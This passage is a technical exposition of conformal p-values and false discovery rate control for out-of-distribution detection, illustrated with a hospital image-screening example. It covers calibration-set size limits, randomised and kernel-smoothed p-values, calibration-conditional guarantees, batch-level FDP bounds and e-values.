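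The FDP in that run was 2/12, or 17%, well above the target. But over 2,000 runs at each of a range of targets, the average FDP never exceeded the target. These runs directly check the FDR guarantee, although they do not test whether background regions in a real search would come from the same distribution as the calibration set, as the simulated ones did.

### Averages and missed outliers

The FDR is an average over calibration sets and batches, and the FDP of a particular batch may be far from it. In a clean batch, every flag is wrong, so any flag makes the FDP equal to 1. With a target of 0.1, BH therefore flags something in at most 10% of clean batches.

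The average also includes batches with no flags, which count as an FDP of 0. If outliers are rare and BH flags something in only one batch in five, an FDR of 10% allows an average FDP of 50% in the batches with flags.

The FDR also gives every batch the same weight, however many flags it contains. If nine batches produce no flags and a tenth produces 30 false ones, the average FDP is 10% even though every flag was false. A shared calibration set makes such clusters of false alarms more likely, as the urn model showed. A hospital with an unlucky calibration set may also have an FDR above the target for as long as it uses that set. Controlling the FDR for a particular set requires stronger methods.

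The target also does not apply to each part of the list. In the ten-image example, the image with a p-value of 0.035 is more likely to be a false alarm than the one with 0.005. A pathologist who checks only the flagged slides from one ward may find that most of them are inliers, even if the FDP for the full list is below 10%.

Controlling the FDR does not limit missed outliers, since a detector that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. BH rarely flags anything when the score is poor, because few batches then contain enough low p-values. An empty list may mean that the batch is clean or that the score does not separate its outliers from normal inputs.

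## Small calibration sets and the smallest possible p-value, from 2021

BH can also return an empty list because the calibration set is too small, even when the outliers are obvious. With n calibration images, no p-value is lower than 1/(n + 1). BH flags R images only if the R-th lowest p-value is at most αR/m. Both can be true only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ αR/m, which means R ≥ m/(α(n + 1)).

BH therefore flags either nothing or at least m/(α(n + 1)) images. With 1,000 calibration images, a batch of 10,000 and a target of 0.1, the minimum is 100.

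Suppose 30 of the 10,000 images come from an unfamiliar scanner and score higher than every calibration image. Each gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/1,001. About ten of the 9,970 inliers will also outscore every calibration image by chance, so roughly 40 images share this p-value. BH would need 100 images with this p-value, so it flags nothing.

It could reach 100 only if, by chance, at least 70 inliers scored above the highest calibration score, and most of the flags would then be false. The urn model gives the probability of this for different numbers of obvious outliers.

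| Obvious outliers among 10,000 images | Chance that BH flags anything | Lowest possible share of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 50% |
| 70 | 6% | 30% |
| 90 | 38% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

The same limit can distort comparisons between methods. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) includes a simulation with ten outliers and 200 calibration points, in which BH could flag either no points or at least ten. To flag any points without including an inlier, it had to flag all ten outliers. The paper warns that the calibration size limits these results.

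### Choosing the calibration and batch sizes

For BH to be able to flag r obvious outliers without any inliers, the hospital needs

n ≥ m/(αr) − 1.

The table gives the smallest calibration set for a target of 0.1. Halving the target roughly doubles every number.

| Batch size | To flag 1 outlier | To flag 10 | To flag 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 999 | 99 | – |
| 1,000 | 9,999 | 999 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 99,999 | 9,999 | 999 |

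Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values*, repeat a rule of thumb that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most applications. At a target of 0.1, that many points are enough to flag a lone outlier among 100 images, but not among 1,000 images.

The table assumes that each outlier scores above the whole calibration set. If 0.5% of inliers would score higher than an outlier, its p-value will be near 0.005 however many calibration images the hospital collects. In a batch of 10,000, BH would flag that outlier only if it flagged about 500 images in total. Adjustments that raise small p-values, such as those that give a guarantee for one fixed calibration set, increase the number of calibration images needed. Weighting for covariate shift can also increase it.

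A slightly larger calibration set can also make a lone outlier harder to flag. In a batch of 1,000 with a target of 0.1, the limit for the lowest p-value is 0.0001. With 9,999 calibration images, the outlier has to score above all of them. With 18,999, it still has to score above all of them, because a single higher calibration score would give p = 2/19,000, just over the limit. With 19,999, one calibration image may score higher. The best sizes are therefore those for which α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. Mary and Roquain showed that the FDR is exactly π₀α at these sizes. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) also reports that false discoveries and misses depend strongly on the calibration size, and restricts that size to certain values for each batch size and target.

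The hospital could instead split the 10,000 images into 100 batches of 100, which would let BH flag even a single image in a batch. But if the 30 outliers fall in 30 different batches, BH will flag all 30 and about 16 inliers, so about a third of all flagged images will be inliers. Each batch still has an FDR of about 10%, because most batches have no false flags.

A different testing procedure would not solve the problem entirely. Mary and Roquain proved that when the calibration sample is too small for the number of tests, no method that learns the inlier distribution only from that sample can perform well. They also showed that BH works with calibration samples down to about that minimum size.

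### Randomised p-values

The smoothed p-value from the early ship detectors, also called a randomised p-value, removes the minimum by using a random number U between 0 and 1. It multiplies U by the number of scores equal to the test score, including the test score itself. An image that scores above all 1,000 calibration images then gets a p-value anywhere between 0 and 1/1,001.

In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, from November 2026, Mingzhou Deng and Yan Fu proved that these p-values are exactly uniform between 0 and 1 for inliers, even when scores tie, if every test image has its own independent draw. The p-values are also PRDS, so BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α. The PRDS proof requires the calibration and inlier scores to be jointly exchangeable, whatever the outlier scores are. When no test score equals a calibration score and no two calibration scores are equal,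 BH flags everything it would flag with ordinary p-values, and sometimes more.

The gain can be small. Suppose that, in the batch with 30 obvious outliers, exactly ten inliers also score above the calibration set. Deng and Fu's formulas then imply a 40% chance that BH flags anything. When it does, it flags between two and three images on average, and a quarter of those flags are false because the draws do not distinguish the ten inliers from the 30 outliers. Repeating the analysis with new draws could produce different flags or no flags.

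Randomized p-values must account for tied scores. Suppose there is one calibration image, and one new image has the same score while another scores lower. Both new images have an ordinary p-value of 1, but the tied image should get a random value between 0 and 1, and the lower-scoring image a random value between 0.5 and 1. A program that stores only the ordinary p-values cannot distinguish the two cases. Deng and Fu tested a version that gives both images the same interval, based on the p-values that are possible with that calibration set. In an example with three calibration scores and many ties, an inlier's p-value was at most 0.75 with probability 0.763. This version is therefore not valid, since that probability should not exceed 0.75.

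### Why the draws must not follow the scores

Independent draws can give the more unusual of two images the higher p-value. Sorting the draws, so that among images with the same ordinary p-value the highest score gets the smallest draw, prevents this, but Deng and Fu showed that the p-values are then no longer valid. When scores do not tie, sorting only changes which image gets which p-value, so BH flags the same number of images, but possibly different ones.

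Their counterexample has one calibration image, one inlier and one outlier. The calibration and inlier scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the outlier's score is just above 0.5. With a target of 0.05, BH's limit for the lower of the two p-values is 0.025. An image that scores above the calibration image has a p-value of U/2, where U is its random draw, so it meets this limit when U is at most 0.05.

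| Order of scores, lowest first | Probability | Chance that the inlier has p ≤ 0.025, independent draws | Same chance, sorted draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, outlier, inlier | 1/4 | 5% | 9.75% |
| Calibration, inlier, outlier | 1/8 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Outlier, calibration, inlier | 1/8 | 5% | 5% |
| Inlier below calibration | 1/2 | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | | 2.5% | 3.09% |

In the first row, the inlier gets the smaller of two draws, which is at most 0.05 with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. In the second row, it gets the larger draw, but this order is half as likely. Overall, an inlier's p-value is at most 0.025 with probability 0.0309. The FDR rises from 0.025, which equals π₀α here, to about 0.0306.

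That is still below the target of 0.05, but the FDR far exceeded the target in a larger simulation. Deng and Fu used 19 calibration scores and 1,000 tests, half of them inliers, and placed all the outliers at about the 97th percentile of inlier scores. With a target of 0.05, the FDR was 2.5% with independent draws and 31% with sorted draws. BH flagged 1.57 inputs on average in both cases, but sorting the draws reduced the average number of outliers among them from 1.44 to 0.14. About 15 of the 500 inliers scored above every outlier, so sorting gave them the smallest draws, and they made up most of the few inputs flagged.

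### What randomisation cannot recover

Even with independent draws, randomisation adds no information about the inlier distribution. Deng and Fu measured the resulting loss of power using inlier scores from a standard normal distribution and outlier scores from the same distribution shifted up by 1.5. They compared ordinary and randomised p-values with exact p-values from the true inlier distribution. The table gives the percentage of outliers with p-values at or below a fixed cutoff, over 4,000 repetitions, each with a new calibration set.

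| Calibration scores | Cutoff | Ordinary | Randomised | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 20.3 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 37.4 | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

With 50 calibration scores and a cutoff of 0.01, randomising raises power from zero to 12.5%, while collecting 450 more scores raises it to 20%. With n calibration scores and no ties, the random draw changes a p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), but the calibration sample often causes a larger error. For a score that 10% of inliers would exceed, a randomised p-value based on 50 calibration scores has a standard deviation of about 0.04, twice the largest change the draw can make.

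Deng and Fu conclude that randomisation does not generally replace a larger calibration set. Their power figures are for single tests, and they leave open how much power BH gains across different calibration sizes and kinds of outlier.

### Using every clean image twice

A hospital with 200 clean images might use 100 to fit the score and 100 to calibrate it, which makes the lowest p-value 1/101. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, use all the images for both purposes. Their leave-one-out version works as follows:

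1. Set aside one clean image, fit the score to the others, and score the image that was left out.
2. Repeat this for every clean image, which gives n calibration scores.
3. Fit the score to all n images and use it to score the new image.
4. Rank the new score among the n calibration scores with the usual formula.

With 200 images, the smallest possible p-value is now 1/201, and the final score is trained on twice as much data, but the hospital has to fit the score 201 times.

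Cross-conformal calibration takes less computation because it divides the clean images into, say, ten groups and leaves out one group at a time. Bootstrap calibration draws many samples of n images with replacement and fits a score to each. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the images, and an image's calibration score is the median, or another summary, of its scores from the fits that left it out.

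Each method also has a "plus" version, which keeps all the fitted scores. It compares the new image with each clean image using a score fitted without that clean image, then counts the clean images that score at least as high as the new one. This makes each comparison fairer, but the hospital has to run many models on every new image.

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested these methods with BH at a target of 0.1 on eight public data sets, where about 10% of the test points were outliers. Each method had the same number of clean points in total for fitting and calibration. The table shows the average percentage of outliers detected on the four smallest data sets with a nearest-neighbour score, using the plus versions.

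| Data set | Total points | Ordinary split | Leave-one-out | Ten groups | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC (breast tumours) | 223 | 7.2 | 60.4 | 58.6 | 63.8 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 351 | 0.6 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 367 | 38.2 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Breast (breast tumours) | 683 | 34.7 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 77.0 |

The gains shrink as the data sets grow. On Satellite, with 6,435 points, the ordinary split caught 35% of outliers and the other methods caught 36–37%. The gains also depend on the score. With an isolation forest on WDBC, the ordinary split caught 23%, leave-one-out caught 33%, and the bootstrap caught only 19%.

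### Why the guarantee is weaker

The proof for conformal p-values requires treating the calibration images and the new image alike. Here, each calibration image is scored by a model fitted without that image but with most or all of the other clean ones, while the new image is not used to fit any model. In the basic versions, the model that scores the new image also has more training data than the models that score the calibration images. The plus versions remove this last difference, but they do not make all n + 1 scores exchangeable.

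In the first version of their paper, Hennhöfer and Preisach said the methods preserved statistical validity. In the revised version, they call the p-values heuristic approximations and give no proof of validity or of PRDS. They say the p-values should work well if leaving out a few images barely changes the score, and they check the error rates with experiments.

In those experiments, the average FDR of the plus versions was never above 10.4%, which is within sampling error of the 10% target. The basic bootstrap had one clear failure, an FDR of 18.9% on the Musk data set with a score called INNE. Its FDR on the same data was 9.3% with the nearest-neighbour score, so good results with one score don't guarantee good results with another.

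The approximation may be worse for very small samples. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) studied leave-one-out ranks for image inspection with as few as eight calibration images. Low p-values were slightly too common among normal images at some cutoffs, although not at the lowest possible one. The problem was larger on MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects, especially after the researchers added noise or JPEG compression to the test images. These changes also break exchangeability, so reusing calibration images was not the only cause. Computing the test and calibration scores from the same amount of data did not restore control of false alarms.

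### Smoothing the calibration scores

Kernel smoothing replaces the calibration scores with a continuous curve. It places a small bell curve of width h at each calibration score s₁, …, sₙ and averages them. The p-value of a test score s is the area under the average curve to the right of s:

p = (1/n) × the sum over i of [1 − Φ((s − sᵢ)/h)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The curve extends beyond the highest calibration score, so p can be as low as the test score requires, without any random draw.

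But the data provide little information about the shape of the curve in that region. For the hospital's nine calibration scores from the first example, a new score of 0.90 has a conformal p-value of 0.10. Kernel smoothing gives about 0.0003 with h = 0.1 and 0.012 with h = 0.2, a 40-fold difference. If inliers have extreme scores more often than the curve implies, the p-values will be too low.

In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) chose the width h that best predicts each calibration score from the others. They compared the three kinds of p-value using BH at a target of 0.1, with bootstrap calibration for all three. About 5% of the test points were outliers. The third and fourth columns of the table show why ordinary p-values often failed.

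| Data set | Calibration points | Outliers in test set | Fewest flags possible with ordinary p-values | Power, ordinary | Power, randomised | Power, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 3 | 6 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 4 | 8 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| WDBC | 178 | 5 | 6 | 28% | 44% | 39% |
| Breast | 222 | 9 | 8 | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 80 | 8 | 26% | 27% | 29% |

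On WBC, BH had to flag at least six points when only three were outliers. Kernel smoothing removed this requirement and caught half of the outliers on average. It had the highest power on all the small data sets except WDBC, where randomised p-values did slightly better. On Satellite, where the calibration set was large enough, the three methods performed similarly.

The kernel method's average FDR was below 10% on eight of the nine data sets and 11.7% on Satellite. Each average comes from only 20 trials, so the Satellite result is compatible with a true FDR of 10%, and the other eight averages are weak evidence that the method controls the FDR.

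Kernel-smoothed p-values have no finite-sample guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer kernel smoothing in their Python package but state that it is not conformal and does not guarantee FDR control. The available theory shows that the p-values become valid as the calibration set grows, if the bandwidth h shrinks at a suitable rate. This result does not establish validity for a set of 100 points, where users have the most to gain from smoothing.

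## Guarantees for the calibration set and batch in hand, from 2021

The 5% false alarm rate and 10% false discovery rate described so far are averages over many hospitals, each with its own calibration set. A hospital with one set of clean images would rather know how its own detector behaves. It may also want to know how many of the slides flagged in this morning's batch are false alarms.

Statisticians have answered both questions with guarantees that hold with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

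### The false alarm rate of one calibration set

Once the hospital has fixed its calibration set and its cutoff α, its false alarm rate is a fixed but unknown number. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how this number varies from one calibration set to another. If the calibration images are independent draws and no scores tie, it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number. The Beta distributions are a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. The result follows from ranks:

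1. A new image has a p-value of at most α exactly when it scores above the ℓ-th highest calibration score.
2. Label each calibration image with the share of all inliers that would score higher than it. These labels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. The false alarm rate is the label of the image with the ℓ-th highest score, which is the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform numbers. That quantity has the Beta distribution above.

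In the first example, with nine calibration images and a cutoff of 0.10, ℓ is 1. The formula then gives the same 7.5% chance of a false alarm rate above 25%.

The next table applies the formula to larger sets.

| Calibration images | Cutoff | Distribution | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of sets | Chance of exceeding 1.5 times the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | Beta(10, 91) | 3.0 points | 4.9–16.4% | 5.5% |
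| 1,000 | 0.01 | Beta(10, 991) | 0.31 points | 0.48–1.70% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Beta(100, 901) | 0.95 points | 8.2–11.9% | below 0.001% |

The first two rows have almost the same relative spread, because in both cases the tenth-highest calibration score sets the threshold. Bates and colleagues note that the standard deviation, as a fraction of the average, is roughly 1/√(nα). The hospital would need about 10,000 calibration images to bring this fraction down to 10% at a cutoff of 0.01.

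Vovk stated the result in terms of the binomial distribution, which is easier to use for choosing a cutoff. If the cutoff is the ℓ-th highest calibration score, the false alarm rate exceeds a limit E exactly when fewer than ℓ calibration images fall among the most unusual fraction E of inliers. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration images and wants a 90% chance that its false alarm rate is at most 1%. The chance of exceeding 1% is 6.6% with ℓ = 6 and 12.9% with ℓ = 7. The hospital should therefore flag only images that score above its sixth-highest calibration score, instead of its tenth-highest. This lowers its average false alarm rate to 0.6%, but also loses some power.

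Vovk also gives the simpler bound that Ishimtsev and colleagues used for data streams. In the earlier example with 1,000 scores, a threshold of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that bound is about 5%, while the exact calculation gives 1.6%.

Tied scores can only make the false alarm rate lower than under the Beta distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. Dependence between calibration images is a more serious problem because the Beta result requires independent draws, whereas marginal validity requires only exchangeability. With 1,000 images from 50 patients, the false alarm rate may vary about as much as it would with far fewer independent images.

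### A guarantee for every cutoff at once

The Beta distribution describes one cutoff that the hospital chose in advance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) chooses its cutoff from the batch, so it needs p-values that are reliable at every cutoff simultaneously. Bates and colleagues call p-values calibration-conditionally valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set,

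P(an inlier's p-value is at most t, given this calibration set) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of hospitals have p-values that are valid for their own calibration set. The other hospitals have no such guarantee, and no hospital can tell which group it is in.

Bates and colleagues obtain these p-values by raising the ordinary ones:

1. Sort n independent uniform numbers from lowest to highest.
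2. Find limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest number is at most b₁, the second-lowest is at most b₂, and so on for all n.
3. Replace an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ, and leave a p-value of 1 unchanged.

This works because the actual false alarm rate at a cutoff of i/(n + 1) is distributed like the i-th lowest of n uniform random numbers. Suppose all n limits hold for the hospital's calibration set, and the hospital flags every image with an adjusted p-value of at most t. If i is the largest index for which bᵢ is at most t, the flagged images are those with ordinary p-values of at most i/(n + 1). The hospital's false alarm rate is then at most bᵢ, which is at most t.

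For a fixed calibration set, the p-values of separate inliers are already independent, so the adjusted p-values are both valid and independent. The hospital can use them in any test designed for independent p-values, including Fisher's. With BH, the hospital's FDR for its calibration set, averaged over future batches, is at most π₀α with probability at least 1 − δ, where π₀ is the share of inliers in a batch.

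The same limits also bound the false alarm rate at every raw-score threshold, like the bounds that Novello and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

### Four sets of limits

Many choices of b₁, …, bₙ satisfy step 2, and they differ in which p-values they raise most. Bates and colleagues compare four.

The **Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW)** version adds the same amount to every p-value:

bᵢ = i/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

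The **Simes** version comes from a generalisation of the inequality behind Simes's test. It keeps the lowest limits small in exchange for larger high ones, since a p-value of 0.6 will not lead to a flag anyway. Its lowest limit is b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n).

The **asymptotic** version makes the added amount proportional to the standard deviation of the i-th lowest uniform number:

bᵢ = i/n + c × √(i(n − i)/n³).

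The constant c grows extremely slowly with n and is about 2.99 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. This version is only approximately valid for a finite calibration set.

The **Monte Carlo** version uses the lower of the Simes limit and a rescaled asymptotic limit. A computer draws many sets of n uniform random numbers and adjusts the scale until all the limits hold in a fraction 1 − δ of the sets. For δ = 0.1, this takes a few seconds even with 10,000 calibration points.

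The next table shows the adjusted p-values for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. For comparison, the second column gives the limit that would be enough if the hospital cared about only that one cutoff.

| Ordinary p-value | One cutoff only | Simes | Asymptotic | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,001 | 0.0023 | 0.0046 | 0.0040 | 0.040 |
| 10/1,001 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| 25/1,001 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
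| 50/1,001 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.089 |
| 500/1,001 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

(Bates and colleagues write that the DKW version raises the smallest p-value above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040.)

The DKW version is nearly useless for finding a few outliers in a large batch because it multiplies the smallest p-value by 40. The Simes and asymptotic versions multiply it by four or five. The Monte Carlo version nearly matches Simes for the smallest p-values and stays closer to the asymptotic version for larger ones, so it has most of the advantages of both.

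For a single test at a cutoff of 0.05, the Simes and asymptotic adjustments are each equivalent to lowering the cutoff to 0.033. The DKW adjustment is equivalent to lowering it to 0.011. With more calibration images, the effective cutoffs for the asymptotic and DKW adjustments approach 0.05, but the one for Simes cannot exceed 0.0375.

The adjustment also worsens the calibration-size problem from the previous section. With 1,000 calibration images, a batch of 10,000 and a target of 0.1, the Simes adjustment raises the smallest number of images that BH can flag from 100 to 460. To flag a single obvious outlier in a batch of 100, the hospital would need about 4,600 calibration images instead of 999.

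The adjustment raises a p-value of a given size less when the calibration set is larger. With 10,000 images, the asymptotic version raises a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.013, compared with 0.019 for 1,000 images. But it still multiplies the smallest possible p-value by about four.

### How much power the guarantee costs

Bates and colleagues simulated 100 users, each with their own 1,000 training points and 1,000 calibration points. Each user tested 100 batches of 1,000 points, of which 10% were outliers. Inliers were scattered around 50 fixed centres in 50 dimensions, and outliers were scattered more widely around the same centres. The score came from a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the inliers. This design gives a separate FDR for each user, averaged over that user's 100 batches.

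With a target FDR of 0.1, ordinary p-values kept the average FDR across users below the target, but more than 10% of users had an FDR above it. The adjusted p-values kept the FDR within the target for at least 90% of users, but had less power. The Simes and Monte Carlo versions had slightly more power than the asymptotic one here.

The researchers then tried the Monte Carlo version on seven public data sets, using scores from an isolation forest, δ = 0.1 and a target FDR of 0.2. They used BH with Storey's estimate of the share of inliers. The "unlucky" columns give the 90th percentile of the FDR across calibration sets, so a tenth of the sets had an FDR at least this high.

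| Data set | Unlucky FDR, ordinary | Unlucky FDR, adjusted | Mean power, ordinary | Mean power, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (spacecraft sensors) | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits (handwriting) | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
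| Cover (forest types) | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| ALOI (object images) | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adjusted figure for credit card fraud is slightly above the target. This is probably measurement noise, since the researchers estimated each set's FDR from a limited number of test batches.

The adjustment reduces power least on the data sets where it is least needed. On Shuttle, KDDCup99 and credit card fraud, an unlucky user of ordinary p-values had an FDR of about 23% instead of 20%, and the adjustment lowered power by at most seven percentage points. On mammography and digits, the unlucky FDR was 27–29%, and the adjustment removed two-thirds of the power on mammography and more than three-quarters on digits. This is probably because BH lowers its cutoff when it finds few outliers, and the adjustment raises the lowest p-values by the largest factor. These two data sets also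 had fewer calibration points than the other three.

An operator with a weak score must therefore choose between an FDR that may be somewhat too high and a detector that finds very few out-of-distribution inputs. Collecting more clean data or improving the score would help with both.

The adjustment matters more when a test combines evidence from many inputs. In another simulation, Bates and colleagues applied Fisher's test to batches with no outliers, at a nominal error rate of 10%. Ordinary p-values gave too many false alarms, especially in large batches, while adjusted p-values kept the error rate at or below 10% at every batch size. But when the batch is about as large as the calibration set, correcting the threshold of Fisher's test directly, as described earlier, loses less power than adjusting the p-values.

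Hennhöfer and colleagues include the Simes, Monte Carlo and asymptotic adjustments in their Python package. In their demonstration on Shuttle data, all three lowered the 90th percentile of the measured error across 20 trials, again with some loss of power. They combined the adjustments with bootstrap calibration, which uses the same data for fitting and calibration. The proof does not cover this combination because the calibration scores are no longer independent values of one fixed function.

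### Bounding the false flags in one batch

Even with calibration-conditional p-values, the FDR is an average over batches. To limit the false discovery proportion (FDP) of the batch in hand, the hospital needs an upper bound on the number of inliers among its flagged images.

Gazin and colleagues used the exact joint distribution of inlier p-values to derive a bound on how many inliers can have p-values at or below t, for every threshold t at once. The bound is a DKW-type inequality, so it exceeds the expected number by the same amount at every threshold. For 1,000 calibration images, a batch of 1,000 and 90% confidence, that amount is about 62 images.

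If every image in the batch were an inlier, about 500 p-values would be at or below 0.5, with a standard deviation of 22, so a margin of 62 is reasonable at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the expected number is 10 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the same margin is 14 standard deviations. If the hospital flags 80 images at this threshold, the bound on the FDP is 72/80, or 90%, which is too high to be useful. A margin of three standard deviations would give a bound of about 23/80, or 29%.

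Song and colleagues let the margin vary with the threshold and find its size by simulation, an approach that Gazin and colleagues had suggested. In their preferred version, the limit on the share of inlier p-values at or below t is

G(t) = t + T × √(t(1 − t)), for t between 0.01 and 0.99.

Below 0.01 they use the value at 0.01, and above 0.99 they use 1. They choose T as follows:

1. Simulate the p-values of a batch with no outliers from n + m uniform numbers, as described earlier.
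2. Find the smallest T for which the limit holds at every threshold in that batch.
3. Repeat this B times and sort the results from lowest to highest.
4. Use the result in position (1 − δ)(B + 1), rounded up. With B = 99 and δ = 0.1, this is the 90th of 99.

The proof uses the same ranking argument as the conformal p-value. The value of T required for a real clean batch is equally likely to have any rank among the simulated values, so the chosen T is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any number of simulations, but with too few the bound is looser than necessary.

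A real batch contains an unknown number of outliers. Song and colleagues imagine replacing each outlier with an inlier, which cannot reduce the number of inlier p-values below a threshold. The number of false flags at threshold t is therefore at most m × G(t), and dividing this by the number of flags gives a bound on the FDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every threshold, so the hospital can compare the bounds at all thresholds before choosing one.

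Two refinements tighten the bound. The first uses the fact that flagging ten more images adds at most ten false flags. If at most 5 of the first 40 flags are false, then at most 15 of the first 50 are false, even if the original formula gives a bound of 20.

The second refinement puts an upper limit on the number of inliers in the batch. Suppose the simulated limit allows at most 60% of inliers to have p-values of 0.5 or lower, so at least 40% must have p-values above 0.5. If only 300 of the 1,000 images have p-values above 0.5, the batch can contain at most 300/0.4 = 750 inliers, and the hospital can use 750 in place of 1,000. This helps most when outliers are common.

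Song and colleagues tested the bound on simulated data like those of Bates and colleagues, with 1,000 calibration points, 1,000 test points and a confidence level of 90%. The bound stayed above the true FDP at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. Some excess over 90% is expected, because the method has to allow for more inliers than the batch contains. The bound was much tighter than that of Gazin and colleagues in every setting tested, and it tightened as the outliers became easier to detect.

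A bound that holds at every threshold is looser than necessary at any particular one, and Song and colleagues say that a tighter bound for the BH cutoff alone has yet to be found. Their method also assumes that the distribution of legitimate inputs has not changed since calibration.

The 90% probability is also taken over the calibration set and the batch together, so if the hospital tests many batches against one unlucky set, the bound may fail in far more than 10% of them. Calibration-conditional p-values are valid and independent on 90% of calibration sets, so the hospital could use them to bound the FDP of each new batch in the same way, by simulating independent uniform p-values. For each of those sets, the bound would fail in at most 10% of batches, but it would be looser because it would allow separately for an unlucky calibration set and an unlucky batch.

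### Choosing the error level after seeing the results

Operators often have a practical goal, such as filling 50 places in a follow-up study. They may start with a target FDR of 0.05, find too few flags, and try 0.10 and then 0.15. The final target no longer limits the FDR, because the operator chose it by looking at the data.

In an extreme case, an operator raises the target until BH flags something. Every flag in a clean batch is false, so the FDP is 1 whatever target the operator reports. If the batch is a single inlier, the reported target is its p-value. With 999 calibration images, the ratio of the FDP to the reported target then averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. For a target fixed in advance, the average ratio would be at most 1.

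Song and colleagues showed the same problem on real data. They looked for drugs and biological targets that bind strongly, among 30,060 pairs whose binding strength laboratories had measured. This is an example of conformal selection, which uses conformal p-values to pick candidates whose unknown outcome is probably above a cutoff. A false discovery is a selected pair that binds too weakly. They simulated an analyst who started with a target false discovery rate of 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until BH selected at least 5% of the test pairs. The final target tended to understate the true FDP, while the simultaneous bound stayed above it. In a separate check, the bound held at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs, compared with the guaranteed 90%.

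Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, propose a different guarantee for levels chosen afterwards, again for conformal selection. They use e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence with an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. High e-values are evidence against it. For a non-negative score, the e-value of a test input is

E = test score / average of the test score and the n calibration scores.

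For an inlier, all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the n + 1 ratios of this kind have the same expected value. The ratios add up to n + 1, so that expected value is exactly 1.

The method sorts a batch of m inputs by e-value and gives an error level to each possible list. For the k inputs with the highest e-values, the level is

m / (k × the k-th highest e-value).

For example, if the fifth-highest e-value in a batch of 100 is 200, the top five have a level of 100/(5 × 200), or 0.10. The operator can look at all the lists and choose any of them. On average, the ratio of the true FDP to the reported level is at most 1. The argument for outlier detection is short:

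1. If F of the k flagged inputs are inliers, the FDP is F/k. Dividing by the level gives F × (k-th highest e-value)/m.
2. Each of the F inliers has an e-value at least as high as the k-th highest. The ratio is therefore at most the sum of all the inliers' e-values, divided by m.
3. This sum does not depend on k, so the limit holds however the operator chooses the list. Its average is the number of inliers, which is at most m.

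(Zhu and Simeone cap the level at 1. The argument above needs the uncapped level, since with the cap the average ratio can exceed 1 if an operator accepts a list whose level has reached it.)

The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets and batches, so the FDP of a particular list may exceed its reported level. But because the ratio of the FDP to the reported level averages at most 1, the FDP can be ten times the reported level or more in at most 10% of batches.

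Zhu and Simeone compared their e-value method with three alternatives on campus recruitment records and the Shuttle data. Reporting the BH level chosen afterwards gave an average ratio above 1. Choosing the level on half of the calibration data and running BH with the other half kept the ratio below 1, as did a simultaneous FDP bound with 90% confidence, but both were conservative. The e-value method came closest to 1. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the simultaneous bound gives a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average.

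Unlike p-values, e-values depend on the scale of the score. In the first example, the nine calibration scores add up to 2.85. New scores of 0.90 and 900 both have a p-value of 0.10, but their e-values are 2.4 and 9.97. Raising the scores to a high power would increase the first e-value. Zhu and Simeone similarly raised a classifier's odds to the third power for synthetic data and to the 50th for real data, so someone has to choose the scale for each application before testing.

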